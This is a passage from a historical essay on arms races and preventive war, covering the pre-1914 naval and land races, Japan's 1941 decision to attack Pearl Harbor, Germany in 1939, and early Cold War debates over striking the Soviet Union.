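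According to the theory of preventive war, Germany did not attack Britain at sea because it had little chance of winning. Germany's decline at sea was also gradual and easy to observe, because battleships took years to build and anyone could count them. Germany could also spend its money elsewhere, since losing the naval race did not leave it defenceless against its neighbours on land.

The German admirals did think of attacking. According to Tirpitz's biographer Patrick Kelly, whom Brose quotes, Tirpitz feared in October 1913 that the whole fleet policy had been in vain and suggested that Germany might have to "roll the dice in a war". In May 1914 his chief aide, Eduard von Capelle, argued that British superiority forced Germany to stake everything on the offensive. By 1916–17, new French and Russian dreadnoughts would bring the three Entente powers (Britain, France and Russia) to 57, against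 44 for Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. The motive in the general argument therefore did appear among the leaders of the weaker navy, although attacking did not become policy.

Italy is a clearer counterexample. In 1913 the Italian and Austro-Hungarian naval staffs planned a joint campaign in the Mediterranean. They were confident of winning in 1914 or 1915 but not after that, because the French would have finished their dreadnoughts. In 1914 the two navies would have had 33 capital ships, most of them older, against 24 French and British ones. But when war came that summer, Italy stayed neutral, and the next year it joined the war on the side of France and Britain.

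Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war. Bönker thinks the race ended early and did not cause the decision for war, though it poisoned relations and fed a panic in Germany about losing its place among the great powers. Brose thinks it directly helped turn a European war into a world war. British ministers feared that a Germany victorious on the continent would go on to dominate the seas. In August 1914, the Admiralty seized two dreadnoughts that British yards had built for the Ottoman Empire, which helped push the Ottomans towards Germany. In both views, the naval race mainly affected who joined the war. Explaining why Germany was willing to start a war requires looking at the armies.

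### The race on land

After Japan defeated Russia in 1905, the Russian army and state nearly collapsed, and Germany and Austria-Hungary were unusually safe for a few years. Russia recovered faster than they expected. Good harvests from 1909 filled its treasury, and in 1910 it reorganised its army to mobilise (call up reservists and form them into wartime units) more quickly. Stevenson considers this reform the best candidate for the start of the land arms race.

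Each round of the race followed a crisis. After the Moroccan crisis, Germany passed an army law in 1912. That autumn Serbia and its allies drove the Ottomans out of most of the Balkans, leaving Austria-Hungary with a stronger, hostile Serbia on its border. In 1913 Germany passed a much larger army law. France answered the same year by lengthening military service from two years to three. Russia answered with the Great Programme, a four-year expansion of the army that its parliament finally approved on 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination in Sarajevo.

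The table gives Brose's figures for peacetime strength.

| Army | 1911 | 1913 or 1914 | Planned for 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 613,000 | 811,000 | |
| Austria-Hungary | 353,000 | 494,000 | |
| France | 594,000 | 850,000 | |
| Russia | 1,345,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,885,000 |

France and Russia already had more soldiers than Germany and Austria-Hungary. Germany's advantages were quicker mobilisation and heavier guns. It had 400 modern 150 mm field guns to France's 104 of similar size, though it needed them on two fronts. The Great Programme would also give Russia 8,358 quick-firing field guns, more than the 6,004 Germany had in 1914.

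Germany's supposed decline is hard to see in the spending figures, because Germany and Austria-Hungary were quickly catching up with France and Russia. Together they spent 70 per cent as much on their armies as France and Russia did in 1911 (£69 million against £99 million) and 94 per cent as much in 1913 (£113 million against £120 million). But Germany had paid for the 1913 law with a one-off tax on wealth, and by May 1914 it was clear that parliament would not pay for another increase. German leaders therefore feared falling behind in the future, because they thought that they had made their last big effort and that their rivals had not.

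If Germany, Austria-Hungary and France had kept their 1914 strength while Russia carried out its programme, the two central powers would have fallen from 61 per cent of their opponents' numbers to 48 per cent in three years. By Fearon's formula, which gives a rough estimate, their chance of winning would have fallen from 38 per cent to 32 if small advantages matter little (n = 1), or from 27 per cent to 19 if they matter more (n = 2). Peacetime numbers are a crude measure, and German officers would have called these odds far too gloomy. But rivals ought to be able to bargain over a shift as gradual as six to eight percentage points in three years, so numbers of soldiers alone do not explain the alarm in Berlin.

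### Railways and timetables

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to beat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army, and then move its troops east. 1914-1918-online's *Conditions of the Russian Railroads before the First World War* counts 32 German and Austro-Hungarian rail connections towards the Russian border, against 13 on the Russian side. As a result, Russia needed a month or more to mobilise and bring its troops to the front, at least twice as long as its enemies.

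In December 1913 France and Russia agreed on a programme of new Russian railways. Stevenson writes that by 1917 or 1918 Russia would be able to move its mobilised divisions to the frontier up to 30 per cent faster. If the journey and assembly had taken 30 days, they would now take about 23. Even a week mattered because the German plan allowed only about six weeks for the whole French campaign, and each day Russia saved was a day on which Germany might have to send troops east before it had beaten France. The plan also depended on taking the Belgian fortress of Liège in the first days of a war, and a Belgian army law of 1913 was going to strengthen its garrison.

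Germany's generals thought their plan might work, but it depended on Russia being slow to mobilize, and Germany had no other plan for winning once Russia became fast enough. This was the sort of threshold Levy had in mind, although the growth that led to it was quite steady.

Timetables also mattered during the crisis itself. After Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, each day Germany waited reduced its head start, and the German plan did not allow the army to mobilise and then wait. This pressure, which was closer to pre-emption than to prevention, left diplomats a day or two when they needed a week.

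Railway timetables can explain the haste at the end of July 1914, but blaming them for the war, as some historians have, goes too far. In the autumn of 1912 Russia held a trial mobilisation and then kept in uniform 350,000 conscripts who were due to go home. By early 1913 the European armies together had nearly three quarters of a million more men under arms than usual, yet no war followed. The timetables also cannot explain why Germany took the gamble of promising to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, because it did so on 5 and 6 July 1914, more than three weeks before any great power ordered general mobilisation.

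### "The sooner, the better"

The most disputed document is a diary entry of 8 December 1912 by Admiral Georg von Müller, who ran the Kaiser's naval office at court. Kaiser Wilhelm II had just learned that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it, and he summoned his naval leaders and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff. In *The "War Council" (December 1912)*, Müller (1912) quotes Moltke as saying, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." Tirpitz objected that the navy would prefer to wait eighteen months. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

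That exchange illustrates most of the theory. Moltke wanted war early because he believed the army was losing ground, while the admiral wanted to wait because he believed the navy would be better prepared later. Moltke's concern was that the enemy could pay for and build more. He expected the war to be decided quickly, so he saw the enemy's greater capacity as a reason to fight soon.

The meeting decided very little, however. Müller wrote that there were "almost no results", and complained that Moltke wanted war soon but had not concluded that Germany should present an ultimatum. Müller's list of those present does not include the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. John Röhl remarks in *Dress rehearsal in December* that few documents on imperial Germany have stirred up and puzzled historians so much.

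The evidence from 1914 is closer in time to the decision for war. In March, Moltke told Bethmann that the army was in a fairly strong position. The 1913 law was already largely in effect, and the French army was temporarily weak because two thirds of its soldiers were new recruits. Brose, citing Annika Mombauer's research, reports that in early June Moltke said he wished things would finally boil over: "We are ready—the sooner, the better for us." During the July crisis he told the Saxon military attaché that Germany would never again find such a favourable situation, since neither France nor Russia had finished expanding its army. An aide heard Bethmann worry that in a few years Germany would no longer be able to hold off Russia.

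After the war Bethmann admitted, "Yes, by God, in a way it was a preventative war." He said the generals had told him that Germany could still fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not in two years' time. Bethmann is not the best witness, because he was defending himself after a defeat and had a reason to shift the blame to the soldiers, but his account agrees with what several people recorded at the time.

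### Was it a preventive war?

The German historian Fritz Fischer made the most sweeping case for German guilt in *War of Illusions* (1969), arguing that Germany's leaders decided on war at the meeting of December 1912 and spent the next eighteen months preparing for it. The timing fits, since the eighteen-month delay Tirpitz had requested ended in June 1914, the month Germany finished widening the Kiel Canal for its dreadnoughts. But in Fischer's account, Germany wanted to dominate Europe as well as escape decline, so it would have been dangerous even if its future had been secure.

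In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that states start major wars mainly because they fear decline. He thinks the danger is greatest when a state leads in military power but trails in economic size and potential, because it can expect its decline to be deep and hard to reverse. Before 1914 Germany had a better army than Russia, but Russia had far more land and people and had only begun to industrialise. Copeland thinks that Bethmann wanted a major war in July and steered the crisis so that Russia would appear to have started it.

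Fischer's version is hard to reconcile with the record of the meeting. If the leaders had chosen a date for war, Müller's remark about results is strange, and so is the lack of preparation for a long war. Lumen Learning's *Militarism and Jingoism* notes that none of the powers planned for the food and munitions that a long stalemate would consume, though leaders who expected to win in weeks would not have stockpiled them anyway. Stevenson finds the evidence that Germany armed to provoke a war inconclusive, but he accepts that its leaders had been considering the option since at least 1912. As late as the spring of 1914, they were also considering new railways and fortresses and further call-ups.

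Copeland's version is harder to test, because much of it depends on what Bethmann privately wanted. At the end of July Bethmann urged Austria-Hungary to consider mediation. Copeland treats this as a show for Britain and the German public. Others think Bethmann had gambled that Russia would back down, as it had in 1909, and tried too late to withdraw when it did not. In that reading the fear of decline still matters, because it made the gamble look acceptable. If Russia gave way, Germany and Austria-Hungary would win a diplomatic victory, and if Russia fought, at least the war would come before 1917. This explains the documents about as well as a deliberate plan does, and it doesn't require Bethmann to have been as skilled a manipulator.

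Austria-Hungary's leaders had their own aim, which was to crush Serbia, whose success was attracting the empire's South Slavs. 1914 was a good moment because the Balkan Wars had left Serbia short of money, ammunition and even rifles. This was also a kind of preventive war, against a small neighbour. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, admitted that a European war would be a desperate gamble without German backing. Without Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia, Germany would still have had its fears in July 1914, but no occasion to go to war over them.

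Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) does not name a single culprit for the war. It describes leaders in several capitals who took risks without grasping where they led, and it gives much more attention than Fischer did to Serbian nationalism and to French and Russian readiness to fight over the Balkans. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that governments used the arms race to intimidate their rivals as well as to respond to danger. Russia's show of force in 1912 is an example.

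French and Russian behaviour is the biggest problem for a purely preventive explanation of the war. Both states were growing stronger, so they had reason to make concessions in 1914 and wait until 1917, but Russia mobilised instead. Stevenson offers several reasons. Russia had backed down over Bosnia in 1909 because it was too weak to fight, and it was now strong enough to refuse. French staff officers had believed since about 1912 that France and Russia could win. The Russian war and navy ministers supported a firm line, enthusiastically by some accounts. President Raymond Poincaré may have feared that France's newly elected parliament would weaken the three-year service law that autumn, so France's rise may have been less certain than it looked from Berlin.

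Both sides were hopeful of winning, so the war probably required misjudgment as well as a decline in Germany's position. The Germans were right that their position was getting worse, but they overestimated how strong it was in 1914, and the French and Russians made a similar mistake about their own. Stevenson concludes that the arms race was necessary for the war and critical to its timing, but far from a sufficient explanation. The historian David Herrmann speculates, in a passage that Lumen Learning quotes, that the same assassination in 1904 or 1911 might not have led to war. That seems reasonable, and it suggests that the race made a certain kind of crisis much more dangerous for a few years.

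### A race that ended without war

Stevenson also describes an earlier race between nearly the same armies. Between 1887 and 1893 Germany, France and Austria-Hungary passed a series of army laws, and Russia raised its garrison in Poland from 227,000 men to 610,000 over about ten years. German generals feared, as they would again before 1914, that their rivals would overtake them. In 1887 Moltke's uncle and namesake, then chief of staff, recommended a preventive war against Russia. Chancellor Bismarck refused, and the race subsided, leaving every side with a larger army.

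Bismarck was part of the difference, since he had the emperor's support and argued that rearmament could keep the peace. The generals' prospects were also worse, because French fortresses seemed to rule out a quick invasion and the General Staff increasingly doubted that it could beat Russia quickly. The idea of going around the French fortresses through Belgium entered its deployment plans only after 1905. The rivalry was also diverted in the 1890s, when France and Russia turned much of their attention to Africa, Asia and their naval competition with Britain. Two decades passed without another major crisis in the Balkans.

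Germany expected to decline in both periods, but in 1914 it also had a plan that seemed to offer a quick victory, an ally with a quarrel, and a chancellor willing to take the risk. Stevenson suggests that arms races are most dangerous when one side is about to overtake the other, and the German cases support him with that qualification. In 1870, when Prussia feared that France would catch up by rearming, Bismarck asked the elder Moltke whether the army was ready, and Moltke told him it was better to fight now than to wait.

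## Japan's attack on the United States in 1941

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the United States Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Within hours Japan was also fighting in British Malaya and the Philippines, then an American possession. The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, and the Japanese leaders who chose war knew it. The attack is the exception Levy allowed to his rule about weaker states, and the clearest example of a country far behind in production attacking the leader.

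Japan had problems besides the production gap. The United States had cut off most of Japan's oil that summer, mainly because of Japanese expansion in Asia, and since 1937 Japan had been fighting a war in China that it could not win and was unwilling to end.

### The fleet that Congress ordered

Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had allowed Japan three tons of warships for every five American tons in the main classes. The United States did not build up to its limit. Walsh (1944), in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, counts 11 American naval vessels begun or funded between the first treaty and the start of 1929, against 125 Japanese. Walsh was a senator who had long campaigned for more ships, so he had a reason to stress the gap, but by late 1941 Japan's navy did have 70 per cent of American tonnage, rather than the 60 per cent set by the treaties.

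In June 1940 France fell to Germany, and the head of the US Navy, Admiral Harold Stark, asked Congress for 257 more ships totalling 1,325,000 tons. The House of Representatives debated the plan for less than an hour and passed it 316 to 0. The Two-Ocean Navy Act became law on 19 July 1940 and enlarged the planned fleet by 70 per cent. In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, the American defence analyst Jeffrey Record (2009) lists 18 aircraft carriers in the programme. Another list has eight, but both have 115 destroyers and 43 submarines.

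Time's *NAVY*, a magazine report from that summer, explained the new programme with "Reason: Hitler." *The Wartime Navy*, a US Navy account, also describes the fear that Germany would conquer Britain and British sea power would disappear. The build-up that left Japan too far behind to catch up was therefore mainly a response to Germany. Time also printed the completion year for each class of ship already on order, including six battleships and ten cruisers due in 1943, so Japanese officers could learn what was coming largely from public sources.

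Japan could not keep up with the United States. In 1941 it made about 7 million tonnes of steel, and the United States made about 75 million. Japanese wells produced about 2 million barrels of crude oil a year, and American wells about 1.4 billion. Japan built about 5,000 aircraft that year, while the United States built about 19,000 military aircraft. Japanese steel mills also depended on American scrap iron. After the United States banned its export in September 1940, the mills had to run below capacity and use up their reserves.

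The first two columns of the table show the Japanese navy's projections, as Record reports them. They account for existing building programmes but not for battle losses. The other columns show rough chances of winning, calculated from these ratios with Fearon's formula. A higher n means an advantage in numbers matters more.

| Year | Japanese tonnage as a share of American | Chance of winning, n = 1 | Chance of winning, n = 2 |
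|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | 41% | 33% |
| 1942 | 65% | 39% | 30% |
| 1943 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 1944 | 30% | 23% | 8% |

Over three years Japan's chances would fall by 18 to 25 percentage points, about three times the drop that the same formula gives for Germany and Austria-Hungary between 1914 and 1917. But nearly all of Japan's drop comes after 1942, and waiting one year would have lowered its chances by only two or three points. The shipbuilding figures gave Japan a good reason to fight before 1943 if it was going to fight at all, but they do little to explain its hurry in the autumn of 1941.

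The tonnage ratio also understates how strong Japan was at the outset, because much of the American fleet was in the Atlantic. In the Pacific, Japan had 10 carriers to the Americans' 3, 10 battleships to 8 and 112 destroyers to 80. Like one of the states in the earlier stock-and-production example, Japan had more weapons at the time but made fewer.

### The embargo

The United States had been restricting trade with Japan since 1940 because of the war in China and Japan's alliance with Germany and Italy under the Tripartite Pact. It stopped selling aviation fuel first, then scrap iron, then copper and other metals, but it kept selling ordinary oil. Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil, and 75 to 80 per cent of those imports came from the United States. The only other convenient source that could meet its needs was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

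On 2 July 1941, at a conference attended by the emperor, Japan's leaders approved a move into southern French Indochina, from which their forces could reach Malaya and the Indies. According to the translated *Decision Reached Following the Imperial Conference of July 2, 1941*, they resolved to continue the war in China and the "coprosperity sphere", their name for a Japanese-led Asia, whatever happened elsewhere in the world. They also accepted, before the embargo began, that the move might lead to war with Britain and the United States.

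President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States on 26 July, so Japan needed a licence for every purchase. Roosevelt did not intend to stop all oil sales. Record quotes him as calling the order a noose around Japan's neck that he would jerk from time to time, and he had warned that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Indies. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and other officials who wanted a harder policy refused every licence. Roosevelt discovered this in August and did not reverse it. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets.

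The severity of the response surprised Tokyo. According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a Japanese account written from the navy's standpoint, the leaders had earlier put the odds of a complete economic break at even or less. Now they had to plan around a shrinking stockpile of oil. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. In September the head of the Planning Board, Teiichi Suzuki, warned that stocks would run out by June or July 1942 even with strict limits on civilian use. In November General Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, expected the armed forces to have none left in two years. The estimates clearly rest on different assumptions about consumption, but even on Tojo's the oil would be gone before the end of 1943.

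Japan's oil shortage did not have to lead to war. In *Japan's Decision for War*, the US Army historian Louis Morton writes that Nagano first advised dropping the Tripartite Pact and reaching an agreement with the United States, because he doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in eighteen months.

### Four months of deadlines

Japan decided policy in liaison conferences, where ministers met the heads of the army and navy staffs. Six of the eight principal members were serving officers. Major decisions then went to an imperial conference for the emperor's approval, which was usually a formality. Between September and December, the participants set one deadline after another.

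| Date in 1941 | Decision or demand |
|---|---|
| 6 September | Choose war if talks show no prospect of success by early October; be ready by the end of October |
| 24 September | The army and navy chiefs ask for a decision by 15 October, so that operations can start by mid-November |
| 5 November | Continue talks until 25 November, later extended to the 29th; prepare to attack in early December |
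| 1 December | Go to war; the attack follows on 8 December, Tokyo time |

On 6 September, Nagano argued that Japan should act quickly. In his *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, he said that Japan's stocks of oil and other materials were shrinking daily while American preparations advanced at a "fantastic tempo", and that by the second half of 1942 Japan would find it hard to oppose the United States. He did not promise victory. He said Japan had no means of invading America or breaking its will, and even if it won a great naval battle, the Americans would probably switch to a long war and rely on their industry. He thought Japan's best hope was to seize the oil, rubber and strategic positions of south-east Asia quickly and use them to hold out. What came after would depend on Japan's total strength and on events elsewhere.

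Record quotes Nagano as saying at an imperial conference that month that Japan would rather go down fighting than surrender. That line does not appear in Nagano's prepared statement, in which he argued mostly about timing and ended with a plea to avoid war if possible. Pride mattered to these men, but Nagano's case for acting early did not depend on it.

The conference approved wording that each side could read in its own way. In Morton's version the leaders would "make up our minds to get ready for war" if talks had failed by early October. The translation used at the post-war trials, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, commits Japan to "forthwith decide upon war". The prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoye, apparently did not think he had agreed to war, but Tojo, then war minister, thought Konoye had.

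In mid-October, Konoye wanted to give way "for a time" on withdrawing troops from China, to avoid a war with the United States. Tojo refused, and Konoye resigned. Tojo took office on 18 October with instructions from the emperor to reconsider everything, but his government reached almost the same decision on 5 November.

Japan then made two offers. The first was to leave most of China after a peace treaty there but keep troops in some areas for about 25 years. The second was to withdraw from southern Indochina at once if the United States would sell it oil and stay out of its dealings with China. Secretary of State Cordell Hull rejected both. The American army and navy favoured a temporary arrangement that would give them more time to strengthen the Philippines, as the theory predicts for a country that is gaining strength. Hull and Roosevelt dropped the idea, partly because they feared it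 would demoralise China. Hull gave the American reply on 26 November, the day the Japanese carriers sailed for Hawaii.

As late as the end of November, Konoye asked why Japan could not simply live with broken trade relations. Tojo answered that this would mean "gradual impoverishment". The planners also had practical reasons to attack in December. They believed that by March 1942 American naval strength and reinforcements in the Philippines would make their plan extremely hazardous. They wanted to finish the Malaya campaign by spring in case the Soviet Union attacked Japanese-controlled Manchuria.

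Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's main fleet, had doubted the wisdom of war with the United States for more than a year. He had seen Detroit's car factories and the Texas oil fields, and in 1940 he told Konoye that he could run wild for six months or perhaps a year but had no confidence in a second or third year of war. Yet Yamamoto also devised the attack on Pearl Harbor and threatened to resign when the naval staff resisted it. If Japan was going to fight, he wanted it to make full use of its early advantage.

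### Production, oil or China

The production gap alone did not lead Japan to decide on war. Congress ordered the new fleet in July 1940. Eight months later, the Japanese naval staff had completed only an "extremely rough" study of a war with the United States and Britain, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy*, another Japanese post-war study. Japan agreed on a strategy for such a war in August 1941, a few weeks after the asset freeze. This timing suggests that the oil embargo forced Japan, which had been worried about its position in the mid-1940s, to decide within a year whether to go to war.

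Japan could not get the embargo lifted because the United States insisted that it withdraw from China, and Tojo's army would not abandon a conquest in which 180,000 of its soldiers had already died. Japan's leaders also doubted that one concession would be enough. In answers prepared for the September conference, the war and navy ministries warned that the United States, once stronger, was "sure to demand more and more concessions". This is almost exactly the commitment problem Fearon describes, stated by officials of the declining state. Their fear was reasonable because the growing American fleet could back up further demands.

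The United States also distrusted Japan. Japan had kept advancing while it negotiated, and American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages. Hull had little reason to believe that Japan would use American oil only for peaceful purposes. A bargain therefore needed credible promises from both governments, and neither could offer them.

Scholars emphasize different causes. Record blames Japanese pride and the threat of economic ruin, and thinks that accepting the American demand to leave China would have meant giving up being a great power. Scott Sagan, whose work Record discusses, rejects the common view that the decision was irrational, and describes a long and painful debate between two options that the leaders hated. Michael Barnhart, in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), starts with officers who concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that a country without its own raw materials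 could not win a modern war. Their search for self-sufficiency helped lead Japan into China, where the fighting made it more dependent on American supplies. Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argues that a country that depends on imports may stay peaceful while it expects to keep getting them, but may become dangerous when it expects to lose them.

These accounts are largely compatible. Barnhart explains how Japan became so exposed, and Copeland explains why that exposure alarmed its leaders. Sagan argues persuasively that the leaders compared their options, though they may have compared them carefully and still judged them badly. Record's emphasis on pride helps explain why they preferred probable defeat to withdrawal, a choice that is hard to explain by economic calculation alone.

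### If the oil had kept flowing

The political scientist Bruce Russett, whom Record quotes, says that Japan would not have attacked without the embargo. This is probably right for December 1941. Japan's leaders had long hoped to obtain oil from the Indies peacefully, the army was preoccupied with China and the Soviet Union, and the senior officers who knew America best were the least eager to fight it. Nagano would also have lost his most urgent argument for war if fuel had still been arriving.

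It is much less certain that Japan would have stayed out of a Pacific war for good. It had begun training three divisions for the tropics in December 1940, and soon afterwards it was printing military currency for south-east Asia. The July decision to move into southern Indochina also came before the embargo. Japan might have attacked British and Dutch territory in 1942, while its fleet was still 65 per cent of the American one. Or it might have turned north, since some leaders wanted to join Germany's attack on the Soviet Union and Japan had 700,000 troops in Manchuria. Record mentions evidence that Roosevelt hardened his policy partly to keep Japan looking south.

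Delay could also have favoured peace. Japan was counting on Germany to defeat the Soviet Union or at least dominate Europe, and the Red Army began its counter-attack outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before Pearl Harbor. By the spring of 1942, the German alliance would have looked less valuable to Japan. A smaller restriction on oil, of the kind Roosevelt first had in mind, might have delayed an attack until then. People now compare the oil cutoff with American export controls on advanced chips. It suggests that a sudden cut in a vital supply can be more dangerous than a rival's slow advance in production.

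Even under the embargo, Japan could have seized the Indies and Malaya and left American territory alone. Morton considers its failure to do so perhaps Japan's greatest mistake. In a February 1941 poll, only 39 per cent of Americans supported risking war to keep Japan out of the Indies and Singapore, and Roosevelt could not be sure of Congress's support. But the Japanese navy thought the United States would fight for Britain anyway, and it did not want American bases in the Philippines beside its route south. Roosevelt had in fact promised the British ambassador American support a few days before the attack. Japan therefore had a pre-emptive motive for striking Pearl Harbor as well as a preventive one.

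### What the factories did to the war

Japan planned a limited war. It intended to take Southeast Asia in a few months, fortify a ring of islands, and make the American advance so bloody that the United States would negotiate peace. Its leaders expected German victories to help, and many of them thought Americans were too soft and divided for a long fight.

The war began well for Japan, though the attack on Pearl Harbor did less damage than it first seemed to. No American carrier was in port, six of the eight battleships returned to service, and the attackers left the oil tanks and repair shops almost untouched. Yamamoto's forecast proved accurate almost to the week when Japan lost four carriers at the Battle of Midway in June 1942, six months into the war.

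The table shows what each side built. The aircraft totals come from official American figures and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a post-war inquiry. The carriers are the large fleet carriers that entered service each year.

| Year | US military aircraft | Japanese aircraft | US fleet carriers | Japanese fleet carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 19,400 | 5,100 | 1 | 2 |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 8,900 | 1 | 2 |
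| 1943 | 85,900 | 16,700 | 6 | 0 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 28,200 | 7 | 5 |

The United States also added nine light carriers in 1943. Record counts 8,812 American naval vessels of all kinds built during the war, against 589 Japanese. (Record's figures for combat aircraft alone have Japan ahead in 1941, by 3,200 to 1,400, but they are hard to square with the totals here, which put the United States well ahead already.)

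Japan's aircraft output rose more than fivefold from 1941 to 1944, and as a share of American output it was slightly higher at the end of that period than at the start. But the yearly gap grew from about 14,000 aircraft to 68,000. The United States sent some of its aircraft to Europe and still had far more than enough for the Pacific. The two navies' carrier figures were close until the end of 1942 and then diverged abruptly, much as the Japanese navy had projected for the fleets as a whole.

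Conquering the Indies did not solve the oil problem either, because Japan had to ship the oil home. Its merchant fleet shrank from 6.4 million tons in December 1941 to 2.6 million at the end of 1944. Japan built 1.7 million tons of merchant ships in 1944, over twice its 1942 output, but lost 4.1 million. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost in the Pacific.

Japan's hope of a negotiated peace failed partly because Pearl Harbor silenced the American opponents of war in a day. Yamamoto had foreseen the difficulty, remarking that to win, Japan would have to march into Washington and sign the treaty in the White House. America's lead in production made a settlement even less likely, because a country that grows stronger every month does better by waiting than by accepting terms. The American government would also have had little faith in a Japanese promise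 after a surprise attack in the middle of negotiations. Gartzke expects preventive wars to be fought to the finish, as this one was, but the expectation of a long struggle did not deter Japan from attacking.

### Germany in 1939

Two years earlier, Germany had gone to war while it was ahead in arms but about to lose its lead. Adolf Hitler had begun rearming in 1933, before Britain and France did so in earnest. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany's position could only get worse after 1943–45, because other countries would have rearmed and German equipment would be out of date. On 22 August 1939, days before the invasion of Poland, he told his generals that the economy could hold out for only a few more years.

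In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the economic historian Adam Tooze takes such remarks seriously and argues that Hitler had good grounds for thinking his chances would not improve. By the late 1930s Germany was spending close to a fifth of its national income on its armed forces and was short of foreign currency for imports. In 1939 the government had to cut the military's allocation of steel and other metals, which held back the production of ammunition and aircraft. Britain and France were speeding up their rearmament and could buy from the United States. Britain built about 7,900 aircraft in 1939 to Germany's 8,300, and about 15,000 in 1940 to Germany's 10,000. Hitler's pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 also promised supplies that would weaken the effect of a British blockade.

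The objection is that Hitler wanted conquest regardless. At the same meeting in 1937 he said that Germany needed more living space and could get it only by force. He had created much of the pressure himself by arming faster than the economy could sustain and forcing Britain and France to respond. The historian Richard Overy adds that Hitler expected both countries to back down over Poland, and that Germany's plans pointed to a great war in the mid-1940s. If so, Hitler was gambling on a small war in August 1939 more than choosing the best date for a large one.

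Tooze presents strong evidence that the arms race affected when Hitler attacked. But if Britain and France had stopped rearming, Hitler would have had more time to prepare and no less reason to attack, so the German case is weak evidence that a rival's production lead drives an otherwise peaceful state to attack.

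## Large military leads without a superpower war, 1945 to 1989

Germany and Japan went to war when they thought their position would get worse if they waited. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union kept up an arms race for more than forty years, with military leads far larger than any before 1914, and never fought each other directly. In Sample's data, the link between arms races and war disappears in this period. At different times each country was far ahead, far behind or afraid of being overtaken, so the Cold War tests the argument for both the leading and the trailing country.

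### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. In the table, the American figures up to 1950 come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The Soviet figures for 1949 and 1950, and both figures for 1962, come from the historian David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The figures in the last row are approximate.

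| Year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 |
| 1947 | 32 | 0 |
| 1949 | 235 | 2 at most |
| 1950 | 369 | a handful |
| 1962 | over 27,000 | about 3,300 |
| 1986 | about 23,000 | over 40,000 |

The American nuclear stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to a government fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in the late 1970s. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the world total in the mid-1980s at more than 70,000.

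In its first years, the American atomic monopoly would have helped less in a war than it appeared. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. That December the chiefs approved a war plan, Offtackle, which assumed that the Western allies could not hold Western Europe. Under the plan, they would bomb the Soviet Union, keep Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back onto the continent much as they had between 1942 and 1945. Holloway finds signs that Soviet planners expected a similar war.

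Some Americans still wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, suggested in 1946 that the United States should destroy any unfriendly country's atomic programme before it became a threat. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread, although leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against an American ideal. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly supported starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

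Matthews and Anderson spoke out a year after the Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly. Until that test, American officials had expected the monopoly to last several more years, so there was little urgency about using it. Afterwards the American lead was shrinking, and officials had an estimate of how fast it would shrink.

### Why Truman and Eisenhower rejected preventive war

In April 1950 a group of officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department finished the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret study of American policy after the Soviet atomic test. The Council used CIA estimates that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. Nitze's group feared that by mid-1954 the Soviet Union could deliver a devastating surprise attack. The group considered continuing existing policy, isolation, war, and a rapid military build-up.

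NSC 68 rejected preventive war first on military grounds. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet leaders surrender and that the Red Army could still take most of Eurasia, so the result would be a long war that ruined Western Europe. It also argued that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" to Americans, and that a stable international order would be hard to build after such a war. The document was top secret, so the moral argument was not meant to impress the public. NSC 68 made an exception for pre-emption, saying that the United States should try to forestall a Soviet attack that was already on its way or about to start.

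The United States also had a reason not to attack that Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 lacked. It could halt its decline by building more weapons, because it could outproduce the Soviet Union. According to NSC 68, the United States spent 6 per cent of a $255 billion economy on its armed forces, or about $15 billion, while the Soviet Union spent 14 per cent of $65 billion, or about $9 billion. In an emergency, each could devote about half of its output to the military, investment and foreign aid, or about $128 billion for the United States and $33 billion for the Soviet Union. The United States built more weapons after the Korean War began in June 1950, and its defence budget tripled in three years.

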